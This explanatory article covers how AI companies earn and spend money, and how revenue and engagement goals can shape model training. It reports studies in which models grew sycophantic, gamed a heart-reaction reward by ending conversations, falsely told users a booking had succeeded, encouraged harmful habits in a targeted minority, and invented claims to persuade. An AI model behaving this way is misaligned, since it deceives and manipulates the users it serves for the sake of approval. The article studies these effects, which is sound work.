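# Commercial incentives for autonomous and personalised AI

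## How AI companies make money and what they spend

Commercial incentives for autonomous and personalised AI are the financial reasons companies have to build systems that act with less human checking, and systems that adapt to each user and keep them coming back. A commercial incentive is a difference in expected profit between two choices a company could make, whether or not anyone there intends the result. OpenAI, which makes the ChatGPT assistant, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earn most of their money by selling AI models. Google and Meta compete with both and can fund their AI work from advertising. Each company's sources of income and spending commitments largely explain which products it has reason to build.

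### Training, inference and the general-purpose model

AI companies pay for computing both to train a language model and to run it. Training is the long computation that produces the model. The company pays for it once per model, before any customer uses the model, and the cost does not depend on how many people later use it. Inference cost is the computing cost of running the trained model, and it rises with use. Companies usually measure that use in tokens, which are short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.

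If training a model costs F and each use costs c, the average cost over N uses is F/N + c. A hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train and one cent per use to run would cost an average of $1.01 per use over a billion uses, but two cents over a hundred billion. If those hundred billion uses were split evenly across ten markets, such as legal research, programming and tutoring, training a separate $1 billion model for each would raise the average cost to eleven cents. One general-purpose model serving all ten would keep it at two cents if it also cost $1 billion to train, and would be cheaper than separate models as long as its training cost stayed below $10 billion. The seller also wouldn't have to guess in advance which markets will pay.

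Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales, on serving its customers. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That figure more likely covers the whole research budget, including salaries, because Anthropic's entire computing bill for those six months was about $8.9 billion, according to figures from the research firm Sacra. Either way, Anthropic spent several times as much on developing models as on running them for customers.

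A company pays the fixed cost of training once per model, but it has to keep training new models because rivals keep releasing better ones and its product would soon be outdated. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, makes this point in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and counts failed training runs and research staff among the costs of keeping up. Each generation of models therefore needs a wide market to cover its fixed cost.

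Specialised models make most sense for tasks that are narrow, repetitive and very frequent. A general-purpose model is usually larger than a narrow task requires, and the customer pays for that size at every use. Suppose a payments company could adapt a small model for $2 million and run it at 0.2 cents per transaction, compared with one cent for a general-purpose model. It would recover the $2 million after 250 million transactions, which a large processor might handle in a month. Rolfes expects some pressure towards specialised models, and remarks that a financial firm using Claude to write software has little need for a model that knows medical vocabulary.

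Downloadable models are a more serious problem for the seller. Some developers publish a trained model for anyone to run, and whoever runs it pays for inference but not for training. Competition then pushes the price of comparable work down towards c, so the company that spent F has little margin from which to recover it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that Amazon released its first such model, Ergo, in December 2026 and that early users received it well. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, tentatively connects this with price cuts by competitors.

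A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per finished job. Rolfes told Axios, in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), that by his own modelling, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could cost less per successfully completed task than rivals with lower token prices, because customers pay for fewer repeat attempts and less checking by staff. If he is right, a company can keep charging a high price for a general-purpose model as long as it stays noticeably more reliable than the free ones. This is one analyst's estimate, not a controlled comparison, but the leading companies have to believe the same about their own products.

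### Five ways of charging

The simplest arrangement is the flat subscription, in which a person pays a fixed sum each month and the company covers the inference cost, however much that person uses. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT cost $8 a month for the Go plan, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. Within a plan, a light user is more profitable than a heavy one, provided the light user doesn't cancel.

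Usage-based pricing charges by the amount of model use, and the payer is typically a business or a software developer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million tokens that the customer sends in and $25 per million that the model produces, according to Morningstar's interview. At those prices, reading 200,000 tokens of program code and writing 20,000 would cost $1.50. Agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, cost much more to run because every step uses tokens. Tom Lauricella, who conducted the interview, described companies whose spending had gone from nothing to $10 million because of what individual developers were doing.

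Business seats are closer to how office software has long been sold. An employer pays a set price per employee per month, so the person who signs the contract is often not the person who uses the product. The employer also gets administrative controls and contractual assurances that a consumer plan lacks. Contracts can combine pricing methods. Kahn describes Anthropic steering large customers towards multi-year deals in which they commit to a fixed minimum spend and get cheaper tokens in return.

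With advertising, a third party pays for the user's attention. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test labelled advertisements beneath ChatGPT's answers for American users on the free and Go plans. Goldman cites a Financial Times report in which an unnamed person close to OpenAI said the company expected advertising revenue in the "low billions" of dollars that year.

The last method ties payment to an outcome. A business might pay for each customer complaint an AI system resolves, or a shop might pay a commission on each sale an assistant brings in. Rolfes predicts that Anthropic's metered pricing will give way to payment per completed task, because companies want bills they can forecast. Buyer and seller would have to agree on what counts as completed, and someone would have to check. Payment by result would also make the AI company bear the cost of failed attempts, which the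 customer pays for under metered pricing.

### Annualised revenue, and what the accounts show

The number AI companies quote most often is annualised revenue, or run-rate revenue. This is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying the latest month by twelve, as the software developer Willison (2026) explains. A company that earned $5 billion in October would report annualised revenue of $60 billion, whatever it had earned in January.

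Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue by scaling up 28 days of metered use and one month of subscriptions. The figure was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). No outside party has verified the internal data behind it. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure, but *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) says it combines income from active subscriptions with a projection from recent usage.

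When a company is growing fast, its annualised revenue is much higher than the revenue it has recorded. Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion. The $81 billion annualised figure fairly describes the pace in October. Using it as a forecast assumes that customers will keep using the product at that pace, which most metered contracts don't require.

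| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion (leaked) | $17.0 billion (company accounts, unaudited) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion before stock-based pay (leaked) | $0.57 billion after stock-based pay (company accounts, unaudited) |
| Annualised revenue | about $50 billion, end of November (leaked) | about $81 billion, end of October (reported by the company, unverified) |
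| Customers | more than 100 million paying users (press report) | more than 11,900 worth at least $100,000 over twelve months (reported by the company) |
| Where revenue comes from | roughly half consumers, half businesses (press report) | about 80% metered business use, first half of 2026 (company accounts) |

The figures in the two columns differ in reliability as well as size. Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, takes the quarterly figures from an amended version. The 2026 accounts are unaudited, but a company faces legal liability for false statements in a prospectus. American rules also require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, so the 2025 figures are the most reliable available. Anthropic had revenue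 of nearly $4.6 billion that year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), and a loss of $42 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. Of that loss, $34 billion was an accounting charge. Similar charges explain most of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed on them rose as the company became more valuable. These charges involved no cash payment, so the operating result is a better guide to the business.

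OpenAI is still a private company, and its figures reach the public through investors and anonymous sources. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites one person familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI told investors about the $10 billion quarter. The number of paying users and the even split between consumers and businesses come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). The $10.9 billion operating loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Together they make up the $13.5 billion loss that Landymore reports.

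Comparing revenues also requires care. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale as its own revenue. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some of its partners (凤凰网). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 and OpenAI's records $80. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces, so the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion somewhat overstates the difference in money received. Investors have misread such numbers before. In October 2026, AI shares fell on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026).

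The gap in profitability between Anthropic and OpenAI remains under every counting method. Before stock-based pay and some other charges, Anthropic made about 15 cents on each dollar of third-quarter revenue, while OpenAI lost $1.09. This is probably partly because Anthropic's customers mostly pay per token, while a large number of ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI pays for the inference behind every free answer, which gives it a strong reason to find advertisers.

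Anthropic's narrower base carries its own risk, since its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. At that rate, Anthropic's growth depends less on winning new customers than on getting existing ones to give it more work.

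Neither Google nor Meta needs its AI assistant to make a profit soon. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion in its last financial year, according to Fortune (2026), and Goldman puts its advertising business at $265 billion a year. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets almost all its revenue from advertisers. Both companies do need to keep people from taking their searches and spare time to someone else's assistant, and both already have the sales force and measuring systems that OpenAI is now building. As of January 2026, Google ran advertisements in the AI summaries on its search pages but not in its separate Gemini app.

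### Computing commitments, listings and the growth they require

Training and inference both need data centres, and companies reserve them years ahead. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, nearly all of it for computing. Press reports have given smaller totals, from $518 billion upwards, partly because the company kept signing contracts and partly because reporters counted different contracts. According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

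Much of this money is owed regardless of demand. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that, in a group of contracts worth $630 billion, Anthropic could not cancel about 70% by value. By contrast, many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. Anthropic concluded in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

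Spread evenly, Anthropic's spending commitments up to 2030 come to about $106 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, and made a small operating loss. To keep that ratio while meeting these commitments, it would need about $180 billion of revenue a year, more than twice its annualised revenue for October. The estimate is crude, because some of the money buys equipment that will last for years and Anthropic will surely sign further contracts. Long-term capacity should also lower its costs, since about half of the third quarter's computing bill went on short-term deals, which the company said cost significantly more. Companies make such commitments in large part because reserving too little capacity is also expensive.

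Shareholders also expect growth. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*), and Landymore puts its value at the sale at $1.5 trillion. Alphabet's market value in August was about 34 times its yearly profit. At that multiple, a company worth $1.5 trillion would earn about $44 billion a year, but Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion. Buyers were paying for growth that hadn't happened yet, and Anthropic must now publish quarterly results that show whether it is growing as they expected. However, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026, cover).

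OpenAI is not yet publicly listed, but it faces the same pressure when it raises money privately. In November 2026 it was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By early December its annualised revenue had been flat for two months, about 20% below internal expectations. Forlini reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the valuation and the amount it sought, and that it expected to burn $45 billion of cash over the year.

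Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is about to run out of money. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, nearly three years' worth at its current burn rate. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic held about $131 billion even before its listing, and its operations brought in more cash than they used. Both companies could survive a slow year, but it would damage their share price or next funding round, and with it their ability to pay for the data centres they have already ordered.

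As prices fall, AI companies must sell even more tokens to maintain their revenue. At Vercel, a company that sells tools to web developers and gives them access to AI models, the average price of a token fell by 13.6% in the July data that Rolfes cites. A seller facing that drop must sell about 16% more tokens to keep its revenue level. Vercel's token volume rose by 59% and spending on tokens rose by 37%, so the growth in revenue came entirely from people using the models more.

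## How a revenue goal becomes a model's behaviour

An AI company's need for revenue and more usage affects how its models behave only by influencing the decisions of the people who build them. Managers choose what to measure, product teams compare versions of the assistant, and engineers decide what training should reward.

### Incentive, motive, stated aim and effect

A commercial incentive is a difference in expected profit, so a company can have one without acting on it. Suppose a company can release a flattering assistant or a blunter one, and the flattering one would earn $10 million more a year after subtracting losses from complaints, cancellations and lawsuits. The company then has an incentive of $10 million a year to release the flattering one, even if nobody there has calculated the difference and it releases the blunter one.

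A motive is the reason someone acted, and the evidence for it is messages, memos and testimony, but people often infer it from the incentive instead. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied posts about ChatGPT's flattery and found that many of the users believed OpenAI had made the model agreeable on purpose to keep them engaged. They may be right, but their posts are not evidence of what OpenAI decided.

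A company's stated aim can differ from its incentives and from its employees' motives. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI describes its aim for ChatGPT as "healthy engagement". Only a study of the people who use the product can establish how it affects them. A company can sincerely want to help its users, count return visits as a sign that it is helping, and end up with a model that flatters them, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

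In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange compares the developer of a long-term assistant to a trustee, who must act in someone else's interest. On this view, a developer can have a conflict of loyalty as soon as engagement or retention figures shape training, even if no user is harmed. Evidence that a company trains on such figures would therefore establish the conflict, but not harm to users.

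### From sales target to training

A hypothetical company wants more subscription revenue. Its managers notice that people who open its AI assistant every day rarely cancel, so they adopt daily use as a metric. The product team runs an A/B test, giving two versions of the assistant to different users, and more people come back to version B. Engineers see that version B's answers also get more thumbs-up ratings. They add those ratings to the reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The next model gives more of the kinds of answers that users rate thumbs-up.

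| Link | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue goal to company metric | Planning papers or bonuses tie the metric to sales | The company pursues the metric even where it loses money |
| Company metric to A/B test | Versions that win on the metric go out despite worse results elsewhere | The company regularly rejects versions that win |
| A/B test to reward signal | Training records include the user reactions that did well in tests | User reactions never enter training |
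| Reward signal to model behaviour | Two models, trained alike except for one signal, behave differently | The behaviour is the same with and without the signal |

The last link is the easiest to test, because a company can train a model twice and change only one thing. The link between revenue and metric is the hardest for outsiders to test, because the evidence is in internal documents. A/B tests can also affect behaviour without any change to the reward signal. If a company trains ten candidates, releases the one people return to most, and repeats this at every update, its models will drift in much the same direction as if it had rewarded return visits in training.

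### Why training can teach a model to please

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers from people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines scores for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for its models, and whether users like them.

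Much of the scoring starts with human ratings. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's preferences. In the standard Bradley–Terry formula, a rater prefers an answer with score a to one with score b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), so equal scores mean an even chance. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the probabilities to add up to one, where β measures how hard the company pushes towards high scores.

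Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. Before this training, the model agrees 30% of the time. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, the reward model scores that answer about 0.41 higher, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. With β at 1, the trained model agrees 39% of the time. With β at 4, it agrees 68% of the time, more than twice as often as before.

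Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training increases it when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-scoring ones. Sycophancy may not increase even if most raters favour agreement, because a few strong preferences for corrections can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

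To see how often the condition holds, they took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Reward models trained on human feedback therefore score the truth higher on most questions, but on a large minority, harder training makes the model worse.

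Unlike a paid rater, a user who gives a thumbs-up also asked the question and may hold a mistaken belief expressed in it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that user ratings therefore produce more sycophancy than independent ratings. Users also can't see everything the model does. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed in one task, users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that it had booked the ticket.

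In another task, simulated users discussed harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify that 2% from their background information and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss this. Real people may not rate answers the way the simulated users did, but Williams and colleagues claim only that a small minority plausibly would.

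### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta has published a case with real users that covers several of the steps from a revenue goal to a model's behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a user reaction they could use to train Meta's AI assistant. They found that people who gave hearts to a larger share of its answers on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. A share ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The team chose hearts partly for this reason, trained a reward model to predict them, and then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight hearts received.

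| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | no change | no change | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | up 9.7% | down 4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | up 28% | down 16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The assistant became more cheerful as the weight on hearts rose, and the number of hearts grew most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from about 0.10% of answers to 0.13%. Han and colleagues write in their summary of findings that the method preserved helpfulness and safety, which is fair for the moderate version but not for a version whose helpfulness score fell by 16%.

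People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the aggressive version learned this pattern. It sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeated its farewells turn after turn. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

Because the three versions were otherwise alike, the experiment is strong evidence that the reward signal changed the model's behaviour. The evidence linking that signal to retention is much weaker. Meta chose hearts as a reward because they were associated with retention, but satisfied people may both leave hearts and come back without one causing the other. The published test results are also for hearts, not return visits. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which could well shorten conversations and may have worked against retention.

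### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

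The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh these impressions against the good test results. It gave more weight to the results, began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day.

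Users soon complained that ChatGPT was absurdly flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a reported case in which a user had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them on speaking their truth. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

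Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and their report differs from the company's account in several places. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure things such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", and it attributes the launch to positive signals from users. Four employees told the Times more specifically that people were more likely to come back daily to this version, known internally as HH. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure of success for the product team.

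The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the launch decision. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test reports. If it reached the people who approved the launch, OpenAI's description is too mild.

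OpenAI said the rollback gave users a version with more balanced behaviour. But that version, from late March, was one of those Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept that version to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

There is good evidence that a favourable A/B test led to the launch, because OpenAI admits it. The evidence on the role of the thumbs-up reward is weaker. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which fits the company's explanation, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model with and without that reward. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reported that the company trained GPT-4o on return rates. On the evidence so far, OpenAI used return rates to help choose which finished candidate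 to release, and ratings helped shape how the candidates behaved.

It is less certain whether revenue drove the interest in return rates. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company watches them because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That may be sincere, and return rates also matter to a company that sells subscriptions. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is fairly direct evidence that a commercial goal became a product metric, but it dates from six months after the GPT-4o launch.

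Georgetown Law asked who authorised the April update and what results OpenAI required before a release. Legal proceedings may produce some answers. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company in October.

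In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not explain how it would measure satisfaction. If the measure is whether people keep coming back, the remedy would bring a commercial metric closer to training.

### Two sources of sycophancy

Some flattery comes from raters, who tend to prefer answers that match their views. Any company that trains a model on human preferences will get some of it, whatever its business model, and so would a charity. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, which found this preference in existing rating data and sycophancy in several commercial assistants.

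Other flattery may persist because removing it would make people use the model less. Showing this would require evidence that a company had a less flattering version of similar quality, learned that people used it less, and kept the flattering one for that reason. Even if the flattery began with the raters, keeping it could become a commercial choice once the company knew about it and knew how to reduce it.

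The incentive for such a choice seems real. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. It also reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. The makers of these models have similar raters and similar reasons to keep users, so either could explain why so many models share the trait.

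In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who did not know which chatbot they had used liked an extra-sycophantic one no more than the ordinary one, and possibly less. This suggests that companies may have already set flattery at about the level users prefer. If so, making a chatbot more or less flattering would reduce its use, so companies would have a reason to keep the current level. However, training on raters who resemble users would lead to about the same level without any commercial decision.

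OpenAI's record is mixed. It released HH after good results with users, despite its testers' doubts, but withdrew it within days. In August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, and some users complained that it was cold. Turley wrote in October that this safer version was not connecting with users, and OpenAI soon let customers choose a friendlier personality. This is probably the closest public evidence that lost use affects how agreeable a model is, although offering a friendlier option is different from keeping a model that endorses false beliefs.

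*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes a different commercial route to sycophancy, in which the company gains nothing from agreement itself. In the paper's mathematical model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised, and users can't tell how reliable it is on a given subject. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe. If they check all answers at the same rate, it does best by exaggerating in the opposite direction. The theory predicts that sycophancy will vary with how reliable the assistant is on each subject, which researchers could test.

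The remedy for flattery depends on its source. Where it comes from raters, Shapira and colleagues show that a company can subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the example of the user with a mistaken belief, a penalty of 0.41 would bring agreement back to 30%. The company would need a reliable way to detect such answers, and nobody has yet measured how much this minimal penalty would reduce general usefulness. If flattery also brings people back, the penalty would reduce revenue, giving a company a reason not to apply it even if it knew how.

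### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025) ran the most direct experiment on competition and model behaviour in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

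The model wrote two messages about the same item. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 audience members, who each commented on the messages and chose one. One form of training taught the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. The other, which El and Zou call text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Finally, the trained and untrained versions competed for the audience's choice, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems.

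| Task and model | Training | Wins against untrained version | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Preferred messages | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | Preferred messages | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
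| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou tested two models, Qwen and Llama, for five problems, including populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts. After training, problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's social media posts. In one case, one of the trained models described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

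The summary of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different forms of training. Misrepresentation rose 5.7% in the version that gained 6.3 points and 14.0% in the version that gained 5.9. The election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. For social media, the gain of 7.5 points and the 188.6% rise in disinformation come from the same model.

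Relative changes also make small differences look large. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches in a thousand, which is less than the variation between three runs of the detector on the untrained model's pitches (1.76% to 2.54%). So few extra false pitches can't account for a gain of nearly six points in sales, so the model must have won most of its new customers by other means. The tripling of invented figures in Qwen's posts is much harder to explain as noise, but the disinformation test flags any figure missing from the source, which could be a careless error as easily as a deliberate falsehood.

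The choice of audience affected the results. The main audience consisted of short biographies, including some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou used demographic profiles instead, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

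*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Microsoft and Princeton, comes closest to an independent replication. The researchers trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and rewarded them almost entirely for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. Against a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made inventions easier to identify than in open-ended sales talk, but the model that detected them also served as the juror.

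Honest methods such as logical argument also swayed the juror, but the reward didn't depend on whether the model used them or fabrication. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonesty. Competition for approval therefore doesn't force a model to lie, but a company that rewards approval alone lets training determine which methods the model uses.

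Other simulations also found deception, with exceptions. Bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) showed strategic deception. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and came to misrepresent their abilities. But a run of reinforcement learning in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) produced no statistically clear change in behaviour. That run may have been too short, since it lasted 50 steps, compared with 100 for the Old Bailey models.

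All these experiments concern how reward affects behaviour, and they make it very plausible that a model will invent things if training rewards approval from an audience that can't check its claims. They can't show how often this would happen in a real market, where buyers return goods, read reviews and sue, or whether companies train their models on approval alone. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise false claims.

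El and Zou did test one result on people. In 925 comparisons, 38 participants chose the trained Llama's product description 520 times, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. Each participant made about 24 of the comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than 925 independent choices would be. Participants also saw only the descriptions, not the products. The test shows that the sales gain carried over to people, but not that false claims caused it or that customers would still believe such claims after using the product. El and Zou add that if AI agents come to do people's shopping, simulated buyers will resemble real ones fairly closely.

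## Why a system that acts can be worth more than one that advises

An AI system can recommend a flight or book one. The model and all the work up to the last step may be the same, but booking the flight saves the customer more effort. It also removes the customer's chance to notice a wrong date before the purchase. How much autonomy a customer will pay for depends largely on how much effort that check takes and who bears the loss when nobody catches a mistake.

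### What autonomy means

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person approving or checking each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it similarly, as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, and its example keeps the agent's model, tools and task the same while autonomy varies across five levels. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the middle level, the agent plans the research, reads the literature and asks the user for feedback. At the highest level, the user only observes.

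Capability is how well a system performs a task. A model that can write a whole program unaided has little autonomy if it must ask before changing each file. Feng and colleagues also describe the reverse, an agent that can use only a calculator but does sums in the background all day unsupervised. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of tests for agents. Under the framework in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an organisation considers what an agent can do when deciding how much autonomy to allow, but may allow much less than the agent could handle.

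Automation means a machine does work a person used to do. Software that translates every word of a contract automates the translation completely, but it has very little autonomy if a lawyer compares each sentence with the original before anyone signs.

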